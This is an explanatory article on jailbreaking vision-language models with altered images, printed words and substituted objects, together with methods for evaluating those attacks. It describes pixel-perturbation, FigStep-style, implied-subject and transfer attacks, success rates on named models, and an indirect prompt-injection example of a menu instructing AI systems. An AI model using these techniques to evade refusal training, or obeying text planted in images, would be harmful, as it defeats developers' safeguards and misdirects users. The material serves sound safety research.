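# Jailbreaks of vision-language models through altered images and substitute words

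## How does a vision-language model read a picture, and how does it learn to refuse?

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes pictures and text together and answers in text. People use them to read charts, translate signs and describe photographs. One early service, Be My AI, described pictures for blind and partially sighted people. By September 2023 its 16,000 test users were requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), the safety document for the model behind the service.

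Developers also train these models to refuse requests that the model judges harmful. A jailbreak is an input that a user designs to get the model to answer such a request anyway. Researchers have found that altering a picture, or replacing a harmful word with a harmless one, can sometimes work. Why a picture makes a difference depends on what the model receives when someone uploads one and on what refusal training teaches.

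### From pixels to vectors

Most vision-language models have three parts: a visual encoder, a connector and a language model.

The encoder first cuts the picture into a grid of small squares called patches. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) gives 16 by 16 pixels as a typical patch size, so a picture 224 pixels on each side would yield 14 × 14 = 196 patches. The encoder turns each patch into a vector, a long list of numbers, and runs the vectors through a transformer, the type of neural network that language models also use. In the transformer, each vector picks up information from the others, and the resulting vectors are called visual tokens. Each token still belongs to a place in the picture, but *ConvCue* (2026) points out that it may also carry context from elsewhere. For example, the token for a patch of tennis ball can hold some information about the net behind it.

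A language model cannot use these vectors directly, because its own vectors stand for words and pieces of words. The connector, often a small neural network, converts the image vectors into a form the language model can use. According to *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026), developers usually take an encoder that has already learned to process images and train a new connector for each language model they attach it to.

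The last step is to join everything into one sequence. In the notation of *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025), the language model's input is

H = (v₁, …, v_m, t₁, …, t_n),

where the v's are the picture's m vectors, the t's are the n vectors of the user's words, and all of them have the same length. From there the model works as any language model does. It writes its answer y one token at a time, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the steps:

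P(y | v, t) = ∏ₖ P(yₖ | v, t, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁).

Each new token depends on the picture, the question and whatever the model has written so far.

When a user uploads a photograph of a racket, the model can process it without the word "racket" appearing at any step. A filter that searches the user's text for forbidden words can therefore miss the object. OpenAI conceded in 2023 that it had to rely on the visual system itself for content inside images.

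The model also composes a refusal token by token, like any other answer, so the refusal can come late. Tang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Reminder*, studied two open models on two sets of harmful requests and found that signs of refusal tended to cluster near the end of the response, after the model had begun to comply. They attribute this partly to the formula above, because once an answer has started in one direction, the likeliest next token usually continues it.

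### What refusal training teaches

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in a very large body of documents. The model has no particular tendency to refuse anything until developers add one.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI teaches refusal to its reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The first stage is supervised. The developers give a model a request along with the written safety policy for that kind of request, and record its reasoning and answer. A second model filters out unsafe answers. The developers then train the model on the remaining examples with the policy text removed from the requests, so that it learns to recall the policy without being shown it. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a grading model scores them, and training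 makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The older version of this recipe taught the model either to comply fully with a request or to refuse it. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI call the result brittle. They give the example of two requests for the same technical information, one worded neutrally and the other slightly more suggestive of harm. OpenAI's o3 answered the first in full and flatly refused the second. It had learned to react to the request's apparent intent, which a user can change without changing what the answer would contain.

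Their replacement, "safe-completions", grades the answer instead. Each answer gets a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, each between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, r = h · s. For example, a detailed answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness but 0.2 for safety gets a reward of 0.18. A polite refusal that points to safe alternatives might score 0.5 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety, for a reward of 0.5. The model learns to prefer the refusal, and in borderline cases to give general information without the operational detail. Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in this part of their training, using about 9,000 real user prompts. The new method made answers safer when the request had both legitimate and harmful uses, and left safety about the same when the request was plainly malicious. OpenAI ran and graded this comparison itself, but it was fairly well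 controlled.

The change probably helps with pictures, since a grade on the answer depends less on how the request came in. The problem remains, though, because the model still has to work out what its answer is about, and some of that information may exist only in the picture.

### Why the examples have mostly been text

Developers usually train the language model, including for safety, before they add vision. When OpenAI added vision to GPT-4, it found that the new model refused harmful text as reliably as the text-only version had. The model still needed training on requests that text training could not have covered, especially those in which harmless words and a harmless picture together make a harmful request. OpenAI made examples of these by adapting its text-only refusal data and having people check the results. After this training, the model refused 97.2% of the requests for illicit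 advice in the company's internal test.

Picture examples existed from early on, but they were derived from text and required extra work. A summary of *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, a study of four picture-based attacks on six leading models, makes the stronger claim that safety training "relies almost entirely on text examples". This is hard for outsiders to check because companies rarely publish what goes into their safety training. They do test models on disallowed requests that mix text and images, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model generally did better on these than its predecessor.

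### Jailbreaks, and two reasons they work

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), the most influential account of why safety training fails, predates widespread vision models. It defines a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic answer to a forbidden request by submitting a modified version of it. It sorts the outcomes into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases, including those where the model did not understand the modified request. The definition also applies to requests with pictures, where the user can modify the text, the image or both.

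Prompt injection is a different problem from jailbreaking, although people often confuse the two. Suppose a user photographs a restaurant menu and asks for a summary, but someone has printed an instruction on the menu telling AI systems to recommend the soup. The user is the target of this attack. OpenAI calls it an "indirect" injection, an attempt to use third-party content to redirect the model away from what the user asked. The company uses "direct" injection for a user's attempts to override the developer's instructions. A model can learn to resist the menu's instruction by treating text inside a photograph as having no authority to give orders. In a jailbreak, the instruction comes from the user, whom the model is supposed to obey, so the model can't identify the attack by its source and has to judge what is being asked.

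Wei and colleagues trace jailbreaks to two causes, the first of which they call competing objectives. Developers train a single model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm. These goals usually agree, but a user can write a harmful request so that refusing it conflicts with one of the first two goals, and the model does not always refuse.

The second is mismatched generalization. Pretraining is much broader than safety training, so a model gains abilities that its refusal examples don't cover. When a harmful request relies on one of these abilities, the model understands it and answers instead of refusing. Greater ability can therefore create new weaknesses. Unlike GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 could follow requests written in a certain text encoding, but it applied fewer safeguards to them than to requests in plain English.

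The three researchers tested GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 on 32 harmful requests, taken or adapted from the developers' own safety testing, and then tried the strongest attacks on 317 more. In control tests, when they changed an attack on GPT-4 so that it no longer put the model's goals in conflict, it lost most or all of its effect, as their explanation predicts. But they had no access to either model's training data, and they describe their confirmation as indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats the two causes as the prominent hypothesis, and adds that the specific reasons for failure are not yet understood well enough.

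Wei and colleagues concluded that bigger models would not fix either cause and that safety mechanisms would need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a condition they call safety-capability parity. Claude v1.3 seemed to support this, since it resisted every role-play attack they tried but fell to others. Newer results look somewhat better. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on fixed sets of jailbreak attempts, half of each set written by an attacking model it had kept out of training, and still reports high refusal rates. Safety training can apparently protect against attacks it did not include, though how well it does so for pictures is a separate question.

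Image jailbreaks seem to be a case of mismatched generalization, since vision-language models can interpret a wide range of images but learn to refuse mainly from text. Competing objectives may also contribute, because developers reward these models for inferring what a picture doesn't show directly.

### A banana at the tennis match

Someone edits a photograph of a tennis match, replacing the player's racket with a banana. The court, the net, the ball in the air and the player's swing are unchanged. What is the player holding?

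If someone asks what the player in the picture is holding, "a banana" is correct. If they ask what the player would normally be holding, the answer is a racket, and a capable model can give that answer too, although the picture doesn't show one. Both answers rest on grounding, the connection a model makes between a word or concept and what is shown in a picture. The model connects "banana" to a particular patch of the image and "racket" to everything around that patch.

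There is decent evidence that models do both, and that the two can interfere. In *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) assembled some 18,000 images, most of them everyday scenes in which a new object replaced the original, and asked open models to name the object. The models were right about 80% of the time with the original object, about 50% with a replacement that suited the scene well, and about 40% with one that suited it poorly. Most of the drop therefore has little to do with the scene. The models named replacements of the same kind as the original (a laptop for a laptop) as accurately as the original, so changing the picture doesn't in itself explain the drop either.

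Merlo and colleagues got cleaner evidence by adding visual noise. When moderate noise covered the object, models still named the original objects about half the time but almost never named the replacements, evidently because they were relying on the rest of the scene. When the noise covered the background instead, they got better at naming objects that did not belong there, as if the scene had been biasing them towards a wrong answer.

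*ORIC* (2025), which introduces a benchmark built around such mismatches, first reports a smaller test of the same effect. The test reused 50 yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present, keeping the pictures and correct answers and changing only the object named. Where the answer was yes, the new question named an object that was in the picture but clashed with the setting. Where the answer was no, it named an object that was absent but fitted the setting better than the original one. Four models that had been nearly perfect on the original questions did much worse on the new ones.

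Models also infer in the other direction, from an object to its likely surroundings. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) tested models on pictures of a single object without its scene. In 84% of trials, InternVL predicted a scene that was plausible for the object it had named, while LLaVA did so in 62%. The models in the naming study were small, with at most about 7 billion parameters, so their error rates are a poor guide to the best systems of late 2026. The finding that models combine an object with its setting is more likely to hold up.

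Both abilities are useful. A blind person who asks what is on the table needs the model to report what is there, and one tester of Be My AI complained to OpenAI that the tool had "very confidently" described a menu item that did not exist. A blind person also benefits when the model uses the surroundings to recognize a half-hidden or blurred object. OpenAI uses the term "ungrounded inference" for conclusions that neither the picture nor the text supports, such as guessing a stranger's job from a portrait, and it trained GPT-4V to refuse requests for such conclusions about people. Inferring the missing racket is different, because the court and the swing support it well.

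A safety check that relies only on the first ability lists what the picture shows. It finds a player, a ball, a net and a banana, and passes the image as harmless. The list is accurate but omits the racket, which is the subject of a question about the player's usual equipment and which the model can infer from context when it answers. This is harmless for a racket, but if the missing object were one that the model should not help with, the check would have approved a request without identifying its subject. Some published attacks work this way.

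Having the check infer what is missing would close that gap. But photographs often contain odd objects in odd places, and a model that treated each one as a sign of hidden danger would refuse many harmless questions about them.

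## In what ways can an altered picture weaken a refusal?

A picture can weaken a refusal in several ways. Suppose a developer had trained a model to refuse all questions about tennis rackets. A user could ask openly about rackets and attach a picture whose pixels contain a pattern that makes the model more compliant. The user could instead print the word "racket" in the picture and leave it out of the typed question, or attach a photograph of a racket and ask about "this object". Or the user could send a picture of a tennis player holding a banana instead of a racket, so that only the surroundings suggest the racket, and ask about the player's usual equipment.

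Most published attacks follow one of these four patterns, and a few combine two. The location of the harmful meaning largely determines what a defender can detect. A filter on typed text can catch the open question about rackets, but the typed text in the other cases gives it nothing to detect. An attacker using printed words, photographs or edited scenes needs only a service that accepts uploads, while one using a pixel pattern has usually needed a copy of the model.

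### Changes to the pixels

Qi, Henderson and colleagues published one of the first attacks of this type in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (2023). They adjusted the pixels of a panda photograph to make an open model more likely to produce a set of 66 derogatory sentences. With the altered photograph attached, MiniGPT-4 also obeyed harmful instructions that were unrelated to those sentences and that it mostly refused when given the original. Two other open models, InstructBLIP and LLaVA, behaved similarly.

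The attacker needs the model's weights, the numbers set during training, to calculate how each pixel affects the probability of a given answer. Pictures suit this calculation better than text because a pixel can change by a tiny amount, whereas an attacker working with text has to swap whole words. There are also far more possible pictures to choose from. Qi and colleagues calculated that the number of possible pictures that fill 32 positions in MiniGPT-4's input has more than 362,000 digits, while the number of ways to fill the same positions with words from a 10,000-word dictionary has 129 digits. Their equivalent attack through text took about 12 times as much computation as the one through pictures.

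The model can read the typed request, but the vectors from the altered picture shift its behaviour so that it fails to refuse. Qi and colleagues compare the picture to a tuned prompt, an input calculated to make a fixed model act as if it had received extra training. Ordinary photographs don't produce such vectors, so refusal training probably didn't cover them.

The request is still in plain words, so in principle a defender can fairly easily screen it with a separate filter that receives only the text, which the picture can't influence. Recognizing the altered picture is harder, because it contains no forbidden object or word, just a panda with some noise on it.

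That noise varies in how noticeable it is to people. In *JaiLIP*, Mia and Amini (2025) tried to make the changes less visible and more effective, and tested the result on BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4, two small open models. An automatic toxicity scorer flagged 33.7% of BLIP-2's answers with a clean picture and 69.2% with an altered one. For MiniGPT-4, the figure rose from 28.0% to 66.4%. An older pixel method they ran for comparison reached 64.0% on BLIP-2, about five points below the new method.

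The scorer measures toxic language, such as insults and threats, so these figures are not attack success rates. A model can write toxic text without giving anyone real help with a harmful task. The claim that the changes are "imperceptible" is also hard to accept. On a standard similarity scale where 1 means an identical picture, the altered picture scored 0.474, while the mildest version of the older method stayed closer to the original at 0.598.

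*FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards* (Zimmerman, 2026), an article from the researchers' own university, reports their concern about small businesses that use lightly protected models for jobs such as customer service. The concern has some basis, since anyone can download an open model and then have all the access the attack requires. But BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 are research models from 2023, and a business choosing a model today would have much better options.

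Newer open models have the same weakness. In *Jailbreak Connectivity*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) attacked three of them with full access to each. Typed requests alone succeeded 5–6% of the time. Qi and colleagues' method raised the success rate to 23–26%, and Zhang and colleagues' method raised it to 84–98%. Refusal training evidently gives little protection against an attacker who has the model's weights.

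### Do pixel attacks work on other models?

The leading commercial developers keep their models' weights secret. To attack those models this way, someone would have to build the picture on an open model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the commercial model. Text jailbreaks and attacks on image classifiers often transfer, and Qi and colleagues reported some transfer among their three models, so there was reason to expect that these pictures would transfer too.

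In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues tested whether pictures built to jailbreak some models also work on others. They used more than 40 open models and built pictures against single models and against groups of eight. Each picture worked on every model they had built it against but on almost none of the others, even when two models shared an image encoder or a language model.

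Altered pictures largely failed to transfer to other models, except near-copies of the attacked model. In one test, the target models had the same starting point as the attacked model and differed only in having received some extra training data. A score for harmful help, assigned by Claude 3 Opus, rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60% on these models, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked one. A picture built against eight near-copies of a target usually worked on the target almost as well as a direct attack. A company that lightly adapts a public model therefore probably inherits some of that model's vulnerability to these pictures. Schaeffer and colleagues said that they had tried hard to achieve transfer and largely failed, but had not shown it to be impossible.

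Some of the same researchers later proposed an explanation. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, distinguish changes to a model's input from changes to its internal representation, the list of numbers into which it converts the input. Take a simple model with output

f = w · φ,

where φ is the representation and w the weights that turn it into an output. A second model can compute exactly the same function in rotated coordinates, with representation Q⁻¹φ and weights Qᵀw, where Q is the rotation. Any change to the input affects both models equally, because they give the same output for every input. But suppose an attacker adds a push δ directly to the representation. The first model's output changes by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ, and the two can be very different.

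If the rotation is random and δ is the best possible push against the first model, its effect on the second model is as likely to hinder the attack as to help it. The average size of that effect is about √(2/(πH)) times the effect on the first model, where H is the number of values in the representation. For 4,096 values, that is roughly 1.2%.

Gupta and colleagues argue that a picture acts more like a change to a model's internal representation than like ordinary input, because the connector inserts the picture's vectors directly among the word vectors. Each model usually has its own connector, so the same picture becomes different vectors in different models. As evidence, they trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points. Changes to the pixels transferred between the classifiers, while changes to the internal layers mostly did not. They also built text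 jailbreaks that transferred between vision-language models, though success ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the target model.

The explanation fits the failures well, but it depends on an analogy. Pixels are input too, and pixel changes did transfer between the classifiers. If an attacker could find patterns that different encoders and connectors process similarly, the explanation would no longer rule out transfer.

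Two studies from 2026 suggest that this is possible. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) first confirmed that Qi and colleagues' original attack transfers badly. On five open models not used to build the picture, the attack succeeded on 41.5% of requests from one test set, while the same models answered 40.6% without it. On two other test sets, the models answered fewer requests with the attack than without it.

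Cui and colleagues' own method, which they designed to transfer between models, had a 32.3% success rate on three small commercial models, up from 20.0% without an attack. The altered picture may not explain the whole increase, since the method also rewords the typed request. On one open model, rewording the request without a picture raised the success rate from 22.9% to 51.1%.

Zhang and colleagues report the strongest transfer so far. Pictures they built on a small open model succeeded on 41.9% of requests to GPT-5.6 and 47.1% of requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro. These rates probably overstate the danger, because the 13 categories they average over include financial advice, legal opinion and political lobbying, where a helpful answer is often harmless. Cui and colleagues dropped three similar topics from one of their test sets for fear of inflating the results. In the illegal-activity category,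 Zhang and colleagues report lower rates of 20.6% and 29.9%. They give no rates for typed requests alone on the two commercial models, so it is unclear how much the pictures added.

Still, 20% on illegal activity is substantial transfer. The finding that pixel attacks work only on the model they were built for seems right for the methods of 2023 and 2024, but it is no longer safe to assume that it holds for commercial models.

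### Words printed in the picture

FigStep (2023) is the best-known attack that uses printed words. It puts the harmful request in the picture and keeps the typed text harmless. The attacker needs no access to the model's internals but must make a separate picture for each request.

The attack relies on the model's ability to read text in images and on refusal training that consists mainly of typed examples. This gap should be comparatively easy to fix. A defender can extract the words from an image with text-recognition software, which has existed for decades, and run them through the same filter as the typed message. Developers can also add images of written requests to the refusal training.

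How well FigStep works depends heavily on the model. The five open models that Cui and colleagues tested answered an average of 66.5% of harmful requests under FigStep, compared with 40.6% without an attack. But one of the five, a version of LLaVA, answered 80.3% of the requests when they were typed and only 47.9% under FigStep. If a model rarely refuses, an attack has few refusals to get around, and moving the request into a picture may just make it harder to follow.

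Printing a request in an image is not generally more effective than typing it. In *MMJailBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models the same instructions in both forms. The printed ones succeeded 40.6% of the time, compared with 50.7% for the typed ones.

### Pictures that show the subject

Other attacks pair the request with a picture that openly shows its subject. The main examples, both from 2024, are HADES and MM-SafetyBench, a benchmark of 1,680 harmful requests. MM-SafetyBench has versions with a generated picture of the subject, printed words, or both, so it overlaps with FigStep. The versions that researchers usually re-test require only that the attacker can upload a picture.

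Showing a model a picture of the harmful subject can make it less likely to refuse. When Wang and colleagues added a danger-related picture to requests, the jailbreak success rate rose by 8.5 percentage points compared with no picture, while a blank picture raised it by 2.2. This seems to happen because the model identifies the subject, but identifying it in a picture doesn't trigger a refusal as reliably as reading about it does.

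A picture that shows its subject plainly should be the easiest case to defend against, because an image classifier trained to recognize the subject can flag the picture before the model answers. But the classifier has to judge the picture together with the question, since a photograph of a kitchen knife usually comes with a question about cooking.

### Pictures that only imply the subject

The newest attacks remove the visibly harmful content that a classifier would look for. In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, published in May 2026, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues replaced a dangerous object or a harmful printed word with a harmless one and relied on the rest of the picture to imply the original. They also tested symbol codes and visual riddles, which also hide the subject. None of these attacks requires access to the model's weights.

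Every check on the input can work correctly and still miss the harmful subject, as with the banana at the tennis match. Checking the model's answer works better, because an answer useful to the attacker has to describe that subject in ordinary language. This is also true of the older attacks, whatever the picture contained.

### How the older attacks fare in 2026

Azulay and colleagues also tested FigStep, HADES and the three versions of MM-SafetyBench, using the same six models and judges as for their own attacks. The table gives each attack's success rate, which is the percentage of requests for which at least one of five attempts succeeded.

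| Model | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench (best version) | HADES | Best of the four newer attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.9 | 11.5 | 9.0 | 40.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.1 | 22.2 | 12.0 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.1 | 7.6 | 13.1 | 48.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.8 | 10.8 | 2.0 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 11.3 | 60.8 | 32.0 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 49.1 | 48.7 | 11.0 | 86.2 |

HADES has held up worst, with a success rate that never exceeded 32% and stayed below 14% on five of the six models. MM-SafetyBench still works about half the time on the two open Qwen models but has lost most of its effectiveness on the others. FigStep has nearly stopped working on GPT-5.2, yet it succeeded on almost half the requests to Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model from a developer known for its safety work. Evidently, an attack becomes obsolete only on models trained to resist it, however old it is.

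Azulay and colleagues write that "our method outperforms prior baselines". This holds for five of the six models if it refers to the best newer attack on each. On the sixth, Claude Haiku 4.5, FigStep beat all four newer attacks, and object replacement reached only 4.1%.

It holds less well for the newer attacks individually. Averaged over the six models, the picture code reached about 56%, text replacement 36%, object replacement 32% and the riddles 26%. The best of the older attacks, MM-SafetyBench with generated pictures, dates from 2024 and averaged 25%, clearly below the picture code but about level with the riddles. Against whichever older attack did best on each model, a harsher test, object replacement won on three models and the riddles on two.

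The paper also criticizes the older attacks as "model-selective", meaning they work on some models and fail on others. That is fair, but the newer attacks are at least as selective, since the picture code's success rate ranged from 8.2% on GPT-5.2 to 97.5% on Gemini 3 Flash.

In 10 of the 30 results for the older attacks, the success rate after five attempts is identical to the rate after one. Perhaps the four extra attempts never helped, or perhaps some of the older attacks got only one attempt. The paper doesn't explain, but the main result doesn't depend on the answer. If only single attempts are counted, a newer attack still leads on the same five models, and FigStep's lead on Claude Haiku 4.5 grows to 33.0% against 15.1%.

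Other tests of the same attacks have produced rather different success rates. When Zhang and colleagues ran FigStep in the autumn of 2026, it succeeded on 17.3% of requests to GPT-5.6, a later model than GPT-5.2, and on 19.7% of requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used a different judge and a broader set of requests, so these results don't mean OpenAI's models have become easier to attack. In their illegal-activity category, FigStep succeeded on only 4.5% of requests to GPT-5.6.

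Results for one attack also don't reliably predict results for another, even within a family of models. FigStep worked on 49.1% of requests to the larger Qwen model and 11.3% of those to the smaller one, while the MM-SafetyBench version that combines pictures and printed words worked on 44.6% of requests to the larger model and 60.8% of those to the smaller one. A developer who tested only one attack would misjudge which model was safer.

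## How are these attacks tested, and what can make a result misleading?

An attack's success rate is the share of harmful test requests for which a judge finds that the model gave real help. The rate depends on the model and on the researchers' choices about which requests to send, how many attempts to allow, who grades the answers and what counts as help. Two careful teams can therefore report quite different rates for the same attack, as happened with FigStep.

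*Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* reports a test that is good to follow from start to finish, because Azulay and colleagues describe most of their choices and publish enough figures for a reader to check some of them.

### Choosing the requests

A fixed list of requests stops researchers from picking only the requests on which their attack works. The most widely used list is *HarmBench*, for which Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) wrote 510 harmful requests, 400 as text alone and 110 with a picture. They had found at least nine different test set-ups in earlier papers, which made the published results almost impossible to compare. They reserved 100 requests for developing attacks and defences and 410 for the final test. Researchers are not supposed to tune anything on the test requests, because doing so could make an attack or defence look more effective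 than it would be on new requests.

Azulay and colleagues used 159 requests, probably all the plain text requests in HarmBench's test group, which number 159 according to *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024). They made their own pictures instead of using HarmBench's.

The requests on such lists are not always very harmful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined 160 requests from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks. Of the ten political requests, only one clearly asked for something OpenAI's policy forbade, seven were borderline, and two were fine. One attack had succeeded on more than 80% of these political requests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but that result is less evidence of a serious weakness than it seemed.

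HarmBench is better in this respect because Mazeika and colleagues removed or changed requests that people would often make for good reasons. Some mild requests remain, such as a request for a list of tools that collect email addresses from websites, which Azulay and colleagues publish as an example. An average success rate gives it the same weight as a request about a weapon. Averages can also hide that most successes fall in one category. The picture code worked on 13 of the 159 requests to GPT-5.2, and 11 of those 13 were for misinformation.

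A successful attack also doesn't always give the user something new. When one of HarmBench's creators searched Google for 20 requests from each of two older lists, a short search answered about half of them. The plain requests that Azulay and colleagues used follow the pattern of those older lists. HarmBench also contains requests that a search engine can't answer, which come with long background texts or pictures, but Azulay and colleagues left these out of their test.

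The rates could also be too low. HarmBench has been public since February 2024, so developers may have trained their models on it, deliberately or by accident. A model might then refuse these 159 requests more reliably than similar requests that were not in its training data.

### Taking the harm out of the text

Suppose again that a developer has trained a model to refuse all questions about tennis rackets. A researcher wants to know whether the model still refuses when the racket appears only in the picture. If the typed question also mentions rackets, the model could refuse because of the text alone, so the researcher learns little from a refusal.

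Azulay and colleagues therefore rewrote each request, replacing up to four harmful words or phrases with neutral placeholders. For example, "How do I restring a racket?" would become "How do I restring X?" If the model then gives real help, it must have identified X from the picture.

That conclusion holds only if the text is neutral, and "restring" already suggests a racket. Some of the published rewrites have the same flaw. One keeps the verb "commit", which usually precedes the name of a crime. Azulay and colleagues describe the rewritten requests as benign in isolation but report no test of this. A leftover clue could skew the results in either direction, by helping the model infer the subject or by triggering a refusal.

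Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *VLSBench*, offer a simple check. They gave a safety classifier each picture with its text, and then the text alone. If the classifier calls the pair unsafe and reaches the same verdict without the picture, the text has given the harm away. In four picture-based benchmarks, this was true of nearly every pair that the classifier flagged:

| Benchmark | Flagged with the picture (%) | Also flagged from the text alone (%) |
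|---|---|---|
| VLSafe | 91.35 | 91.08 |
| JailbreakV (plain requests) | 65.36 | 65.00 |
| SafeBench | 54.80 | 54.40 |
| HarmBench (requests with pictures) | 30.91 | 30.00 |

The evidence is strong for VLSafe and weaker for HarmBench. The classifier flagged only 31% of HarmBench's pairs, even though Mazeika and colleagues wrote all of them to be harmful. The pairs it missed may well include those where the picture mattered most.

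Benchmarks with this flaw can make a model look safer than it is. Hu and colleagues trained a small LLaVA model to refuse using only text examples, and it gave safe answers to 99.6% of VLSafe's requests. The best version trained on both pictures and text reached 99.9%, so VLSafe alone would suggest that training on pictures adds little. Hu and colleagues then built VLSBench, a set of 2,241 pictures with neutral questions, on which the text-trained models gave safe answers less often than those trained on both.

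### The text-only control

Even with neutral text, a successful attack doesn't show that the picture was responsible, because an indirect request in words might have worked just as well. Azulay and colleagues therefore paired their attacks with text-only controls. The control for the picture code replaces each word with an invented one and supplies the key as typed text. The controls for the riddles describe the same kind of puzzle in words. Object replacement and text replacement share a control that uses typed sentences whose context implies the missing word.

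These controls are one of the study's strengths, although a sentence and a photograph never convey exactly the same information. The main results lack a more basic comparison, the success rate for the original requests typed openly, so a reader can't tell how many of them the models would have answered without any attack.

In the earlier comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, models answered between 31% and 52% of the supposedly harmful requests when asked directly, without any attack. Testing an attack on that list would wrongly count those answers as successes for the attack. The rate is probably lower for HarmBench and the models of 2026, but it would have been easy to measure.

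### How the judges grade an answer

Each attack produces thousands of answers, too many for people to read, so researchers usually have language models grade them. Azulay and colleagues used three judges: Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each judge received the original harmful request and the tested model's answer, and chose one of four grades. If restringing a racket were forbidden, the grades would work like this:

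| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Refusal | The model declines to discuss rackets. |
| 1 | Misunderstanding | The model explains how to peel a banana. |
| 2 | Partial help | The model says that the strings must be tight but gives no steps. |
| 3 | Full help | The model gives clear steps that a person could follow. |

The final grade was the one that at least two judges chose, or the lowest grade if all the judges disagreed. Azulay and colleagues call the resulting success rate a strict lower bound, but if two judges make the same mistake, their wrong grade becomes final.

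Here, an answer counts as full help if a language model rates it as useful. The judges did not test whether the instructions would work, so a fluent answer with invented details could earn the top grade. In HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues count any clear attempt to comply as a success, even if, for example, the computer code in the answer contains errors, because they want to measure whether a model complies separately from whether it is capable of the task. Both definitions are reasonable, but success rates based on one can't be compared directly with rates based on the other.

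### Agreement among the judges

The three judges gave the same grade in 84.3% of 3,975 runs. They disagreed in the other 624, and only 24 of these disagreements (3.8%) were between refusal and full help. Azulay and colleagues take this as a sign that the grading is reliable.

The figures are less reassuring for the success rate, which counts only full help in the main text. The judges split between misunderstanding and full help in 221 of the disagreements, and between partial and full help in 87. Together with the 24, that makes 332 runs, 8.4% of the total, in which the judges disagreed about whether the attack had succeeded.

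If the model writes about "the object" without naming it, its instructions might suit either the racket or the banana, so one judge could read the answer as a misunderstanding and another as full help.

The paper presents the 3,975 runs as covering all evaluations, but testing a single attack on all six models, with 159 requests and five attempts at each, would take 4,770 runs. Testing one attack on five models would take exactly 3,975 (159 × 5 × 5). The agreement rate may therefore come from one attack, and responses to other attacks could have been easier or harder to grade.

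### Agreement is not accuracy

Automated judges can agree with each other and still be wrong, so comparing them with people is a better test. When Mazeika and colleagues did this for HarmBench, their own grading model agreed with human labels 93% of the time, GPT-4 88%, and four older automatic methods 64–75%. In a more recent benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the overall success rate differed by only 0.3 percentage points between GPT-5's grades and those of human experts. Azulay and colleagues report how often their judges agreed with one another, but no comparison with people.

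*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) measured the precision of several judges (the share of the answers they flagged that were harmful) and their recall (the share of harmful answers that they flagged). Three general-purpose language models had precision between 81% and 94%, but their recall ranged from 6% to 65%. Given the same 100 harmful answers, one of these judges would count 6 as successful attacks and another would count 65.

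These judges were also easy to mislead. Adding one sentence of refusal before an otherwise unchanged harmful answer reversed their verdicts 39–88% of the time. This matters because models produce answers that mix refusal with harmful help. In one example from Azulay and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave detailed help and refused only at the end. All three judges on the panel correctly recognized this as full help.

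Errors do the most damage when they affect some models more than others. Chouldechova and colleagues express the measured success rate as

measured rate = r · a + f · (1 − a),

where a is the true success rate, r is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes and f is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose two models each give harmful help half the time. For the first, r is 0.76 and f is 0.16, so the measured rate is 46%. For the second, r is 0.90 and f is 0.30, which gives 60%. The judge is right about 80% of the answers from both models, yet the first looks considerably safer.

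Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two kinds of judge often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of answering safely for harmful help, but rarely made that mistake with other models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges with good scores on ordinary harmful answers could do little better than chance on answers from models under attack, and that their accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the request. Researchers therefore need to measure a judge's accuracy separately for each model and attack that they compare.

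### Judges that are also test subjects

Two of the three judges, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, were also among the six models that Azulay and colleagues tested. A third tested model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is from the same family as Gemini 3 Flash. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety testing, calls it a conflict of interest when a model grades itself or another model in its family.

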